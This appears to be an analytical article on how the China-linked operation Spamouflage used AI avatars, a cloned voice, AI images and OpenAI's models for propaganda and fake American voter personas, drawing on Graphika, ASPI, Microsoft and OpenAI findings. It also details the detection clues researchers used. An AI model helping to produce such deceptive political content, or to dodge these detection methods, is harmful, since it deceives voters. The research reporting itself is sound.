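# Jack Stubbs and Graphika on Spamouflage's use of AI-generated content, 2023–2024

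## Spamouflage, Graphika and the AI news anchors of 2023

Spamouflage is a covert influence operation linked to the Chinese state. Its operators use thousands of fake or hijacked accounts to post videos and cartoons that praise China and attack the United States and critics of the Chinese Communist Party. Others who track the operation call it Dragonbridge, Taizi Flood, Empire Dragon or Storm-1376.

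Graphika, a New York company that maps online communities, exposed Spamouflage in 2019 and has followed it since. Jack Stubbs was the company's main public voice on the subject in 2023 and 2024, as the operators began using AI-generated presenters, images and invented people. He had joined Reuters as an intern in July 2013, reported from Moscow for three years and covered cybersecurity from London from May 2018, before leaving to become Graphika's director of investigations (Roush, *Cybersecurity reporter Stubbs departing Reuters*). By February 2023 he was vice president of intelligence, and he later became Chief Intelligence Officer. Graphika's staff page, *A World Class Team Equipped with Experience*, now describes that job in the past tense. Stubbs has moved to OpenAI, where he and five others wrote the October 2025 threat report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (Nimmo, Bumanglag et al.,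 2025). A 2026 conference listing from GASA, an anti-scam alliance, also places him on OpenAI's intelligence and investigations staff.

Graphika named no individual authors on its February 2023 report about the news anchors or its September 2024 report about fake American voters, so Stubbs's own views are known mainly from what he told reporters.

### How the operation posts

The name "Spamouflage" joins "spam" and "camouflage". Nimmo, François and colleagues (2020) explained in *Spamouflage Goes to America* that many of the accounts mixed their political posts with large amounts of filler about scenery, poetry and sport, often taken from TikTok. The filler may have been a disguise, or a sign that the operators were renting commercial spam accounts.

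The political campaign seems to have begun in the summer of 2019 with Chinese-language attacks on the Hong Kong protesters and on Guo Wengui, an exiled billionaire who often criticised the Chinese Communist Party. Twitter, Facebook and YouTube took down much of the network that August and September. It came back in early 2020 to defend China's handling of the coronavirus, and in June 2020 its operators started making videos in English about American failings.

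The method has changed little. The operators hijack or buy an old account and post a video there. Clusters of fake accounts then like it, share it and leave supportive comments, to give the appearance of a small community. The operators also post the same video on several other channels at about the same time. Nimmo and colleagues examined one YouTube channel, under the name Malcolm Daly, that had posted two films in 2016 that drew more than 150,000 views. It was then inactive until June 2020, when it started posting again, with short clips and political videos. Its 38 videos that year received 472 views in total.

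Numbers like these expose the operation, because its operators find likes easier to fake than views. A Facebook post of one video had 101 likes when five people had viewed it. Two days later it had 41, probably because Facebook had removed some of the accounts that had liked it. The operators were quick, though. When US Secretary of State Mike Pompeo announced measures against Chinese technology companies in August 2020, they posted a three-minute reply on YouTube within 36 hours.

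That 2020 wave drew almost no authentic engagement, meaning views, likes, replies and shares from real users outside the operation. But in its *Spamouflage Breakout* report, Graphika described a handful of better-built accounts that did draw real users and accounted for most of the operation's impact. They included a supposed American businessman and several young women with an interest in geopolitics. This finding, which predates the AI presenters, suggests that carefully built personas mattered more than production technology.

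### Who runs it

Graphika first found Spamouflage through accounts that Twitter had attributed to operators with ties to Chinese state actors. But in 2020 Nimmo and colleagues had not been able to connect the network itself to any government body. They called it "pro-Chinese", a description of its content.

Meta went further in August 2023, when its chief information security officer announced in *Raising Online Defenses Through Transparency and Collaboration* (Rosen, 2023) that the company had for the first time tied activity on more than 50 apps into one operation and linked it to individuals associated with Chinese law enforcement. The company removed 7,704 Facebook accounts and 954 Pages, according to The Hill's *Meta says it disrupted 'largest known cross-platform' China-linked disinformation campaign*. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2023) described operators who seemed to receive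 their internet access and content from a central source. Meta also believed that the operators had bought most of the accounts from commercial spammers in countries such as Vietnam and Bangladesh, according to DW's *Meta uncovers world's 'largest' spam campaign to boost China*. This fits the Vietnamese and Bengali names that Graphika had noticed on Spamouflage accounts three years earlier.

Fortune (2023) pointed out that Meta named no agency. The public attribution therefore covers certain people with police connections but not whoever gives them orders.

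By September 2024 Graphika was attributing Spamouflage to "Chinese state-linked actors" with high confidence, based on open-source indicators and assessments that industry partners had shared. Those partners are less independent of one another than they may seem, because a few of the same people have shaped the public picture of Spamouflage from inside several firms. Ben Nimmo, the first author of Graphika's 2020 report, was Meta's global threat intelligence lead when Meta announced the police link, and by 2025 he was writing OpenAI's threat reports alongside Stubbs. Meta's finding still adds real evidence, because Meta had internal data on its own accounts that Graphika lacked.

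### How Graphika ties an account to Spamouflage

Graphika's analysts work from outside the platforms and rely largely on public material. Graphika's *The #Americans* (2024) explains how they linked a group of accounts posing as American voters to Spamouflage. Details in the accounts' bios were inconsistent, and some profile pictures were stock images. The accounts reshared posts from one another and the wider network, in coordination with Spamouflage accounts on other platforms. They also posted cartoons and videos that researchers at Graphika, Microsoft, the security company Recorded Future and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank, had each identified as Spamouflage's work.

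The shared content is probably the strongest evidence. Many ordinary spammers use stock photographs and repost each other, but few outsiders have reason to help launch an obscure cartoon about a Chinese virologist.

The operators sometimes slipped and let Chinese text appear in their posts. In July 2023, a self-described journalism student with "no home in America" posted a few Chinese characters about a utility bill, and the post later disappeared. A supposed anti-war activist shared a link with a Chinese caption. After checking how X generates such captions, Graphika judged it very likely that the site had written this one automatically. That would mean the operator was using X, or the whole device, in Chinese. Because a great many people read Chinese, such slips are only supporting evidence, and the case has to rest on the other signs.

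Graphika's analysts are cautious about attribution when evidence is limited. Abby News, a TikTok "news outlet", and a known Spamouflage persona posted the same videos within hours of each other, but Graphika did not attribute Abby News to the operation with high confidence.

In this work, Graphika gives phrases such as "very likely" fixed meanings and calls them its estimative language. It printed the same scale at the end of *Agitate the Debate*, its December 2023 report on Taiwan, and at the end of its September 2024 report on the American personas.

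| Graphika's term | Probability that the judgement is correct |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Real chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain(ly) | 95–99% |

Graphika uses confidence levels to grade the evidence separately. High confidence means that several trusted sources agree and that Graphika could fully corroborate them. Low confidence means that the source is untrusted or that the analysts could not corroborate the information independently. When they cannot assign any probability to a claim, they may use "suggest". Graphika's February 2023 report on the news anchors does not include the table of these terms, but its analysts used the same vocabulary. If the scale already applied, their "almost certainly" meant at least 95%.

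### Synthetic faces in 2020

Spamouflage used AI-generated images well before it used AI news anchors. In the summer of 2020, Nimmo and colleagues found clusters of Spamouflage accounts on YouTube and Twitter with GAN faces as their profile pictures. A GAN, or generative adversarial network, is a pair of models trained against each other, one to produce images and the other to distinguish them from real photographs. By then, anyone could get such a portrait by loading a public website, thispersondoesnotexist.com. Other influence operations had already used GAN faces, but they were new for Spamouflage.

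The portraits had flaws. Earrings and glasses frames did not match from one side to the other, backgrounds were blurred, and the eyes were always in the same position. When Graphika's analysts overlaid eight of the YouTube portraits, the eyes lined up, as they did in eight portraits from Twitter. The analysts warned that better generators might soon make this test useless.

GAN-generated faces appeal to the operators because there is no original photograph for an investigator to find. An image search on a stolen photograph may lead to the real person, as it did when Graphika investigated a Spamouflage channel that used a Korean model's picture. The Twitter accounts with generated faces typically had between zero and five followers.

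### Wolf News

In late 2022, Graphika's analysts were following Spamouflage accounts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube when they came across two videos featuring newsreaders. They described the videos in the report *Deepfake It Till You Make It*, published on February 7, 2023.

Much about the videos was familiar to the analysts. They lasted between one and a half and three minutes and combined stock pictures and borrowed news footage with a robotic English voice-over. One accused the US government of meeting gun violence with "hypocritical repetition of empty rhetoric". The other stressed the importance of cooperation between China and the United States to the world's economic recovery. The anchors, a man and a woman presenting for a probably fictitious outlet called Wolf News, were new to the analysts. The outlet's logo was a grey-and-white wolf, and its slogan was "Focus on hot spots and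 broadcast in real time".

The analysts first took the presenters for paid actors. They were thinking of an unconnected operation in Pakistan that they had documented in 2021, which hired commercial script readers to narrate fake news reports. They then ran a reverse image search and found the two anchors all over the internet, selling things in English, Arabic, Romanian and Spanish. The woman had appeared for a consulting company based in India. The man, in an advertisement for freight brokers, introduced himself as "Mr. Cruise" and said he was an avatar.

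All of these videos came from Synthesia, a London company that sells AI avatars (realistic computer-generated people), mainly for training and marketing films. Its website offered both presenters to customers, the woman as "Anna" and the man as "Jason", although he called himself Alex in the gun-violence video.

So the tool saved the operators the cost of hiring actors, but it also exposed them. Unlike a one-off GAN portrait, a stock avatar has a public history, and a match in the seller's own catalogue is better evidence than any judgement about odd lip movements. Such a match is a good reason to accept Graphika's "almost certainly".

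Synthesia subscriptions started at $30 a month, and a video took minutes to make. The company barred political content and promised to screen what customers produced. Four people did the monitoring, according to Popular Science's *This fictitious news show is entirely produced by AI and deepfakes*, which drew on reporting by The New York Times. Propaganda delivered in a calm voice is harder to catch than hate speech or explicit material. Victor Riparbelli, Synthesia's chief executive, told the Times that the company took full responsibility for the lapse and had banned the users behind Wolf News.

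The videos were poor, with scripts full of grammatical errors, and the operators had to rely on their own fake accounts to spread them. None of the Spamouflage videos that Graphika identified got more than 300 views, and some of those views may have come from the operation's own accounts. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said in VOA's *China, Russia Target Audiences Online With Deep Fakes, Replica Front Pages* that he found the clips "almost humorous" when he first saw them, though he also thought them a bad omen. A Chinese embassy spokesperson told VOA that Graphika's report was "full of prejudice and malicious speculations".

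### What exactly was new

Graphika's claim to a "first" was narrower than much of the coverage made it seem. Graphika wrote that it had never before observed a state-aligned operation promoting video of AI-generated fictitious people. Stubbs likewise told the news agency AFP, in a story carried by Hong Kong Free Press, that it was "the first time we've seen" such an operation use footage of this kind for deceptive political content. Adam Satariano, one of the Times reporters on the story, did not limit the claim to what Graphika had seen and wrote of "the first known instance" in a Twitter post reproduced in The Globe Post's *Deepfake 'News Anchors' in Pro-China Footage* (2023).

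Graphika's wording excludes several earlier uses of the technology. Synthetic faces were already familiar, but only as still images. Deepfakes of real people had also appeared in wartime propaganda. In 2022 Meta removed a fabricated video of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, telling his citizens to lay down their arms. China's state news agency, Xinhua, had openly presented an AI newsreader in 2018. Tyler Williams, then Graphika's director of investigations, told VOA that his team was surprised to find the technique in this setting. The words "we observed" also allow for an earlier case that Graphika did not see.

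### The forecast and the caution

Based on these two videos, Graphika predicted that commercial AI products would let influence operations make "increasingly high-quality deceptive content at greater scale and speed". It expected operators to keep using readily available tools instead of building their own, and their output to become harder to detect.

The analysts had some evidence that the technique would spread. Within weeks of their discovery, unidentified people had used the same software to make videos aimed at audiences in Burkina Faso. Synthesia confirmed that its technology was used to make pro-military propaganda there, according to The Record's *Deepfake news anchors spread Chinese propaganda on social media*. The analysts had less evidence for their argument about cost, which they based on Synthesia's prices and an earlier OpenAI study of how language models might make propaganda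 cheaper. Graphika did not show that Spamouflage had produced more videos, or spent less on them, because of the avatars. The analysts also gave no date for their forecast and used no term from the probability scale, so it is hard to judge whether they were right.

The forecast was about content and did not cover whether anyone would watch. Graphika was cautious on that point, and its analysts wrote that AI was one tool among many and "not a magic cure-all". Stubbs made a similar point to AFP, saying that Spamouflage mostly spread "low-quality political spam videos" and that, despite the sophisticated technology, "these latest videos are much the same".

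Williams told VOA of a different worry, that if fabricated footage becomes common enough, people may stop trusting anything they see from news media, real or fake. He called that "kind of a doomsday scenario" and cautioned against exaggerating the present cases.

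## The Taiwan election of January 2024

Taiwan elected a president and a legislature on January 13, 2024, eleven months after Graphika exposed the Wolf News anchors. China's government claims the island as its territory. Its least preferred candidate was Lai Ching-te of the ruling Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), who won the presidency with just over 40% of the vote. Hou Yu-ih ran for the Kuomintang (KMT), which has closer relations with Beijing, and Ko Wen-je for the smaller Taiwan People's Party. Terry Gou, founder of the electronics manufacturer Foxconn, ran as an independent until he withdrew in November 2023.

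Writers on this election often merge two separate findings. Graphika exposed a network of fake Facebook accounts but did not attribute it to anyone or report any AI-generated video or audio in it. Microsoft and several Australian and Taiwanese research groups found AI-generated videos, recordings and images, and tied some of them to Spamouflage. *Targeting Taiwan*, from the Atlantic Council's DFRLab, merges the two findings. It refers to the "sweeping evidence of Chinese election interference" in 2020, says "the same held true" in December 2023, and gives Graphika's network as an example.

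### Graphika's Facebook network

*Agitate the Debate*, which Graphika published on December 13, 2023, counted more than 800 Facebook profiles, 13 Facebook pages, one TikTok account and one YouTube channel in an operation that had been active since at least May 2022.

The TikTok account and the YouTube channel, both named Agitate Taiwan, served as the content hub and posted several new videos a day. Most opened with a title card showing an accusation in Chinese, then cut to footage taken from Taiwanese news or talk shows. The Facebook profiles worked in clusters of about a dozen. Each cluster shared its own set of videos, along with memes, in Facebook groups about Taiwanese news and politics.

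The profiles tagged these posts with identical blocks of hashtags naming the parties, the candidates and the agriculture minister. In one case, several accounts posted the same meme with the same block to different groups within five minutes. The hashtags helped a few of the posts reach the top of Facebook's search results for the DPP, Lai and Hou.

Most of the content was hostile. The operators quickly picked up domestic stories, such as an egg shortage and claims that kindergarten staff had drugged toddlers, and used them to portray the KMT's opponents as corrupt or incompetent. They accused Gou's petition team of trading voters' personal data. When the KMT and Ko's party announced a possible joint ticket, the operators attacked Ko as a secret ally of the DPP. Praise for Hou made up the smallest share of the posts.

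The best technical clue came from TikTok links. When someone clicks "copy link" on a TikTok video, the address includes a number called a web ID. Graphika's analysts found in tests that this number appeared to be unique to one user on one device during one browsing session. Supposedly unrelated Facebook accounts repeatedly shared links with the same web ID, so one person had probably copied the links and distributed them among the accounts. A single match would be weaker evidence, because real users also pass on links that others have copied.

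Other clues came from the operators' attempts to look local. Many profiles used Facebook's "check-in" feature to claim to be in Taiwan, but several checked in to the same café on the same day, which helped the analysts find more of the network. The 13 pages, all created on October 25 and 26, 2022, often posed as supermarkets or convenience stores and had names mocking the DPP's political camp. One was called "The People's Only Diary", probably because the operators had confused the Taiwanese word for "only" with one for verbal abuse. Such mistakes cast doubt on the operators' command of Taiwanese but do not identify them.

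A few profiles used photographs of real people with altered faces. For one, the operators had changed the face in a picture that an apparently genuine Facebook page posted in 2018. The edits, like Spamouflage's GAN faces, were probably meant to hide where the pictures came from. Graphika did not say that the operators used AI to make the edits.

Graphika had high confidence that the activity was coordinated but did not attribute it to any actor. A domestic actor was possible, since all three main parties had faced accusations of covertly steering online debate. Graphika could not tell whether Agitate Taiwan belonged to the operators or to a real person whose videos they had borrowed. YouTube removed Agitate Taiwan's channel for spam and deceptive practices, while TikTok kept its account up and told NPR it had found no evidence of inauthenticity, according to Alabama Public Radio's *Fake social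 media accounts are targeting Taiwan's presidential election* (2023). Meta said the operation had "failed to build engagement among real people", and Graphika also saw little authentic engagement on Facebook, but neither gave figures.

The analysts also forecast that attempts by foreign and domestic actors to manipulate Taiwan's online debate would "very likely" increase before the vote, and this time they used a term from Graphika's probability scale. Graphika credited the report to "The Graphika Team", and Stubbs seems to have made no public comment on the Taiwan election.

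### The fake voice of Terry Gou

The increase came, and much of it involved AI. Microsoft's analysts wrote in *Same targets, new playbooks* (April 2024), a report on East Asia, that they had never before seen a state actor use AI content to try to influence a foreign election. Like Graphika's "first" of 2023, this claim covers only what the company itself had observed. The analysts called Spamouflage the most prolific of the Chinese groups involved, but they distinguished between making AI content and spreading it. Spamouflage's operators had amplified several of the fakes on Microsoft's timeline of the election and had created content in at least two campaigns, so a fake that Spamouflage accounts shared was not always their own work.

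Microsoft found that on election day the operators posted videos in which a voice resembling Gou's endorsed one of the remaining candidates. Gou had formally endorsed nobody. Microsoft judged the voice "likely" to be AI-generated because Gou had made no such statement. That is a good reason to think the recording was fake, but a weaker one to think that AI produced it, since a human impersonator could have imitated him. Microsoft did not name a tool, describe any forensic test, or explain how it had linked these uploads to Spamouflage. YouTube acted before the videos reached "a significant number of users", in Microsoft's words, but there is no published view count.

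The recording followed an open letter endorsing Hou that had circulated online under Gou's name two days before the vote. Gou's campaign office threatened legal action over the letter, and Microsoft noted that the fake recording endorsed the same candidate. But the letter seems to have come from within Taiwan. The Taipei Times (2024) reported that John Hsuan, honorary deputy chairman of the Taiwanese chipmaker United Microelectronics, would not say that he had written it but said that "it had passed through his hands". Spamouflage's operators may simply have seen a local forgery doing well and made an audio version of it.

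### AI presenters and the "secret history" of Tsai Ing-wen

The largest batch of AI videos attacked Tsai Ing-wen, the outgoing president. They were based on an e-book, *The Secret History of Tsai Ing-wen*, which surfaced in December 2023 and accused her of corruption and promiscuity. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, traced how the book spread in *As Taiwan voted, Beijing spammed AI avatars, faked paternity tests* (2024). Someone had uploaded the 318-page document to Zenodo, an open research repository. From January 2, accounts that ASPI linked to Spamouflage flooded X, Facebook, Reddit, TikTok and WeChat with posts about it.

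Within days, videos mentioning the document appeared on YouTube, and ASPI counted at least 490 of them between January 4 and 10. In many, AI avatars posing as newsreaders read the document aloud. The social scientist Austin Wang drew attention to the uploads on January 9, and Taiwan AI Labs, a research organisation in Taipei, then examined the accounts behind them. Most were created between January 5 and 8 and had posted nothing else, according to the organisation's *2024 Taiwan Presidential Election Information Manipulation AI Observation Report* (2024). YouTube suspended all the channels that ASPI had found.

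Estimates of the number of videos differ widely. *From Taipei to Brussels* (Ferenczy and Lau, 2025) draws on research by Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese group that studies Chinese influence, and describes more than 20 versions, including one in Cantonese. That figure probably refers to distinct videos, whereas ASPI counted uploads. In a Microsoft podcast interview, *Gingham Typhoon's Cyber Expansion Into the South Pacific* (2024), Nick Monaco, a Microsoft analyst who used to work at Graphika, spoke of "thousands" of uploads within hours or days. He didn't explain how he got that figure, so ASPI's count is safer to use.

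The operators used several commercial products. Some videos came from CapCut, the editing app made by TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance. ASPI traced one presenter to D-ID, an American company that offered the avatar only to paying subscribers. ASPI also found that another video was apparently made with Weta365, an app from the Chinese company Mobvoi. Monaco thought the operators chose CapCut for convenience, not as part of a high-level conspiracy. "Propagandists are pragmatists," he said. This fits Graphika's 2023 prediction about readily available tools.

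The case that Spamouflage was responsible is reasonable but circumstantial. ASPI called the link "likely". Spamouflage-linked operators had earlier posted a document on Zenodo claiming that Covid-19 came from the United States. The e-book's remaining metadata showed that its author had used WPS, a Chinese word processor rarely used outside mainland China, and the text contained errors typical of conversion from simplified to traditional characters. ASPI also found that accounts attacking Lai had taken part in older Spamouflage campaigns against Guo Wengui and the virologist Yan Limeng. This overlap is probably the best evidence, but it comes from accounts on other platforms, because most of the YouTube accounts were too new to have a history.

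ASPI also cited the hours when the accounts attacking Lai tended to post, 9am to 9pm Beijing time, but this is weak evidence of where the operators were because Taiwan is in the same time zone. Nobody has publicly identified the e-book's author, who used the pseudonym Lin Leshu. According to Daily Maverick's *China may be behind fake videos of Taiwan’s leader, report says* (2024), the Taipei Times reported on January 11 that China may have been behind the videos, citing an unnamed security official.

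Ferenczy and Lau reported that the e-book was downloaded more than 27,000 times, but that figure includes any downloads by journalists and researchers investigating it. None of these groups published total views for the videos. ASPI judged that Chinese influence operations had "likely had a minimal impact" on the result. The DPP kept the presidency but lost its majority in the legislature, which ASPI thought was more likely due to domestic policy and the cost of living than to Chinese propaganda. Doublethink Lab's analysts were less sure that anyone could measure the effect, and admitted that they found it hard to separate genuine opinion from manipulation, according to Taiwan News.

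Microsoft also attributed a series of AI-generated images to Spamouflage. In December 2023 the operators promoted daily memes that accused Lai of embezzling infrastructure funds and counted down the days until voters could remove the DPP. The captions were in simplified characters, which are used in mainland China but not in Taiwan. The mistake suggests that image tools had not improved the operators' knowledge of their audience. Microsoft named no image generator and gave no engagement figures.

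A forged document may have spread further than any of this. On January 7, an anonymous user posted a fake DNA test on a hacking forum to suggest that Lai had an illegitimate child. ASPI linked the accounts that promoted it to a different China-based network that also targeted India. Those accounts mentioned the supposed son nearly 20,000 times. That figure counts their posts, not how many people saw them, but the China Times, a Taiwanese newspaper, also reported the allegation. ASPI did not describe any use of AI in the forgery.

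### Fake voices and fake presenters

The Gou recording used AI to clone the voice of someone voters already knew and take advantage of his authority, while the Tsai videos used AI presenters, who were strangers to voters, to read a script.

Taiwan's fact-checkers saw both kinds of fake from other, mostly unidentified sources. Until mid-December 2023, most false audio and video about the election relied on ordinary editing or on old footage in a new context, according to Taiwan FactCheck Center's *Seeing is not believing*. AI fakes then became more common. In *【謠言風向球】選舉傳言新招! 用AI生成的政治影音 再用假帳號擴散*, a Chinese-language article for the center, 陳 wrote that audio appeals to fakers because recordings of politicians are easy to find and train a model on, and releasing only the voice avoids the work of matching lips to words. Listeners may also feel they are hearing a secret leak.

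The fact-checkers had more evidence to examine in video. In a clip about Lai's supposed mistresses, the AI presenter's eyes and mouth moved unnaturally and the background was visibly flawed. The center found 101 Facebook accounts that had posted, shared or commented on the clip, and nearly all appeared to be fake. As with the Tsai videos, the operators could produce presenters cheaply but still needed fake accounts to distribute the videos, and those accounts made the campaign easier to detect.

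A convincing voice did not guarantee an audience either. In December, a YouTube account with 25 subscribers posted a recording in which "Lai" criticised his own party and called himself "immoral Lai". The voice sounded like his, but the words were absurd, and experts found the voice was synthetic, according to Taiwan FactCheck Center's *【影音變造】網傳影音「賴清德批評民進黨弊案,質疑民進黨口罩荒、快篩荒」* (2023).

A more successful fake showed the US congressman Rob Wittman endorsing Lai. It spread widely on Facebook and TikTok in late December, according to Taiwan FactCheck Center's *【2023/12/25-2023/12/31】闢謠TOP10*. Its maker had taken a 2022 television interview about Ukraine, added a synthetic voice and altered Wittman's lips to fit. The match was imperfect, but Li (2024) pointed out in *Seeing is not believing (part II)* that few Taiwanese viewers knew Wittman well enough to notice. Whether viewers know the speaker may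 therefore matter more than whether a fake is audio or video.

Nobody has published comparable audience figures for the two formats, so the election does not show that AI audio persuades more people than AI video. The Gou recording is a particularly poor test because YouTube removed it quickly. Posting it on polling day was still shrewd, since many people may have voted before a candidate could deny it.

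Later fakes combined the two approaches. In September 2025, a YouTube channel called AI Shared Destiny released an AI-generated video of a conversation between Lai, by then president, and his vice president, Hsiao Bi-khim. The channel called its videos entertainment, but a Taiwanese security official told reporters that many of them amplified Beijing's messages, according to the Taipei Times (2025).

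## Accounts posing as American voters in 2024

In 2020 Spamouflage's operators often attacked the American political system but rarely mentioned US elections. In the months before the 2022 midterms they began to discuss election topics, criticising both parties and their leaders and blaming American policy failures on the political system. From mid-2023 they attacked individual candidates, questioned the legitimacy of US elections and increasingly posed as American voters. Graphika described this shift in *The #Americans*, published on September 3, 2024, nine weeks before the presidential election.

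Graphika based these dates on its own monitoring and published no yearly counts of posts. Microsoft's *China tests US voter fault lines and ramps AI content* (2024) puts the first impersonations earlier, before the 2022 midterms, but links them only to accounts affiliated with the Chinese Communist Party. Microsoft tracks several Chinese groups, so both dates may be right.

Most Spamouflage accounts carried on as before. In *Pro-CCP ‘Spamouflage’ network pivoting to focus on US Presidential Election*, Elise Thomas (2024), an analyst at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), examined the wider network's election posts on X as of January 2024. The operators illustrated many of them with AI-generated images, often of Joe Biden and Donald Trump face to face. Thomas found that most of these posts drew no engagement, or only from other Spamouflage accounts. Some of the attacks on Trump were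 so ambiguous that his supporters might have enjoyed them. In one caption, the operators wrote that his "status as an anti-hero" was making him unstoppable.

### The accounts and their claimed identities

Graphika's sample consisted of 15 accounts on X and one on TikTok that claimed to belong to US citizens or to campaigners for peace, human rights or accurate information, plus one persona that posed as a news outlet on several platforms. Graphika called this a fraction of the larger network.

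The operators decorated the accounts with American flags and pictures of soldiers, and repeatedly used the hashtag #American. At least five of the accounts claimed to belong to voters, soldiers or people who loved America but had lost faith in its government. One supposed voter vowed not to support Biden again. Another claimed to live in a state that allowed abortion and to worry about women elsewhere. The English was often awkward, as in the question "is the present America still our America?" One operator seems to have joked about this in a bio that read "Broken English, brilliant brain, I love Trump" (Klepper, 2024, *China-linked ‘Spamouflage’ network of fake social media users mimics Americans*).

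The operators also made up reasons for gaps in their posting. A supposed anti-war activist stopped posting on May 27, 2023, came back on June 18 and blamed a "depression relapse", adding that a doctor had advised going out to relax.

One of the operators' slips into Chinese was the caption on a link to an X community called "NO WAR". The community's membership is better evidence than the language. Eleven of its 25 members were among the 15 X accounts in Graphika's set, and eleven unconnected Americans would be unlikely to join the same small group. The overlap would be weaker evidence if the analysts had found some of the accounts through the community's member list, and Graphika did not say whether they had.

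Most of the criticism targeted Biden, particularly over US policy towards Israel, and later Kamala Harris, who replaced him as the Democratic candidate. Fewer posts attacked Trump and the Republicans. Spamouflage accounts shared one image of the radio host Charlamagne tha God thinking of Trump as a "fraud" and Biden as a "coward". Graphika concluded that the operators wanted to discredit American politicians generally rather than promote a particular candidate.

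The imbalance leaves some room for doubt, since Thomas had seen a similar one in January and could not tell whether it reflected a preference or just Biden being president. US intelligence officials tended to agree with Graphika. In July the Office of the Director of National Intelligence said that China "probably does not plan to influence the outcome" of the presidential race (Bing and Paul, 2024, *US voters targeted by Chinese influence online, researchers say*).

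### The Harlan Report

Harlan Report, the persona posing as a news outlet, had accounts on X and TikTok. Instagram and YouTube had removed its earlier accounts. Graphika's analysts traced how its operators had changed its identity on X over 15 months.

The operators first presented the X account as "Warrior Harlan", a military veteran in New York who disliked Biden and supported Trump's Make America Great Again (MAGA) movement. In June 2023 they used it to post a cartoon attacking Yan Limeng, a Chinese virologist and one of Spamouflage's most frequent targets.

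Between November 14 and December 15, 2023, the operators changed the handle to Harlan_RNC, presumably to suggest a link with the Republican National Committee. The account now presented Harlan as a 29-year-old Trump supporter with the screen name "Biden Hamas". Under this name, the operators deleted a series of old posts, including the cartoon, and used a profile picture of a smiling young man who had appeared in a Spamouflage-linked video attacking Biden.

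In its last version, the account was called "Harlan Report" and presented Harlan as a 31-year-old Republican influencer in Florida, two years older than it had claimed less than a year earlier. Graphika judged it "very likely" that the changes of identity, the deletions and the avatar were meant to hide the persona's past and its links to Spamouflage.

The cartoon is the stronger link, and a genuine Trump supporter would have had little reason to delete it. The shared face is harder to weigh because Graphika did not name the tool that produced it. If the face came from a commercial catalogue, as the Wolf News anchors did, other customers could have used it too. Klepper wrote that the picture matched one on an earlier Spamouflage account, but Graphika's report shows it in a video.

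Harlan Report posted short, vertical videos made for phone screens. The operators took footage from American news outlets and added a sentence in black capitals on a yellow band or, from late July 2024, in white on burgundy. Some videos carried the persona's logo. Bing and Paul found that the persona's TikTok account posted its first video in May 2024. By September, one clip mocking Biden had 1.5 million views, while the other accounts in Graphika's sample had almost no real audience.

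### Common fireman and Abby News

Harlan was invented as an American, but another account in the report started out openly pro-Chinese. Since 2020, Graphika had followed a persona called Deep Red, a "patriotic" media outlet with a red bird logo. In 2021, Deep Red's videos were among the videos Spamouflage accounts shared most on Facebook, X and YouTube.

One of Deep Red's X accounts, created in March 2023, first posted in Korean under a Korean version of the name. Late that year its operators switched to English and more general pro-China material. Then they renamed it "Common fireman", put up pictures of the US flag and posted almost entirely about American politics. They copied text and screenshots from real US news reports on subjects such as threats against election officials, strikes by health workers and the proposed TikTok ban.

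Graphika had not previously seen an established Spamouflage persona start posing as an American, although Thomas had already documented lesser-known Spamouflage accounts that began posing as Trump supporters in 2023.

Abby News, the TikTok outlet that Graphika could not tie to Spamouflage with high confidence, had also changed identity. It was originally "Abbey", a "pure patriotic girl", and Harlan's X account linked to it during the Harlan_RNC period. That link and the near-simultaneous posting of the same videos are good evidence that the two were coordinating, but weaker evidence that they had the same owner, since spammers who chase the same viral clips may also promote each other.

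### What AI did

In *The #Americans*, Graphika said that some of the political content was "almost certainly" AI-generated (a probability of 95–99% on its scale). It was less confident about Harlan's former profile picture, which it called "likely" to be AI-generated (55–80%).

These percentages don't measure how much of the content AI had produced. Graphika did not give that share, list the AI-generated posts or name any tools. CyberScoop's *Disinfo group Spamouflage more aggressively targeting U.S. elections, candidates* went further than the evidence by referring to accounts "using AI-generated profile pictures". Graphika had identified one likely AI avatar and otherwise mentioned stock images.

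The operators took much of their material from others, sharing real users' posts, copying news reports and captioning television footage. Harlan Report's videos, which reached by far the largest audience in the sample, also reused existing material, and Graphika did not report any AI-generated footage in them.

Some of Spamouflage's operators used OpenAI's models, so OpenAI could see a part of their work that Graphika could not. OpenAI's *AI and Covert Influence Operations* (May 2024) describes what the operators did with a small number of accounts, which the company then banned. Ben Nimmo, formerly of Graphika and Meta, wrote the report.

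The operators generated text mainly in Chinese, and less often in English, Japanese and Korean. In late 2023 they generated articles accusing Japan of polluting the Pacific with wastewater from the Fukushima nuclear plant, and posted them on blogging sites. In April 2024 they staged a conversation on X about Cai Xia, a Chinese dissident. One account criticized her and others posted ten replies. AI models wrote all of it, and OpenAI found no real users joining in.

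The operators also used OpenAI's models to summarise posts by critics of the Chinese government, assess the mood of large numbers of social media posts, and research how to apply for developer accounts. In 2023 the models helped them debug code for revealscum.com, a website that published personal information about Chinese people abroad who had criticised the government and called them "traitors". The operators did not use the models to write the site's content, but the debugging may still have been the most harmful use in the report, because the targets were real people whose details were now public.

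AI produced only a minority of what the operators posted. Many of the accounts that posted generated text posted a larger amount that people seemed to have written, in Chinese and in unidiomatic English. These posts came both before and after the generated ones, so the operators had not simply switched methods. OpenAI put Spamouflage in the second of six categories on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an influence operation spreads. Operations in category two post on several platforms, but outsiders do not significantly amplify them.

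OpenAI did not report that Spamouflage had used its models to pose as American voters, though it described a Russian network that generated comments as invented Americans from both sides of politics. OpenAI can only see what happens on its own services, so Spamouflage's operators may have used another company's model to write their American personas' posts.

### The pro-Trump accounts that ISD found

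In *Pro-CCP Spamouflage campaign experiments with new tactics targeting the US*, published five months before Graphika's report, Thomas (2024) described four Spamouflage accounts on X that posed convincingly as Trump supporters. She called the tactic "MAGAflage". She also described a fifth account that claimed to be Greek but joined in American arguments.

The operators of these accounts talked to real people, which Spamouflage had rarely done. They joined "follow trains", in which Trump supporters agree to follow one another, and asked "fellow patriots" for more followers. The rest of the network did not boost them with fake likes.

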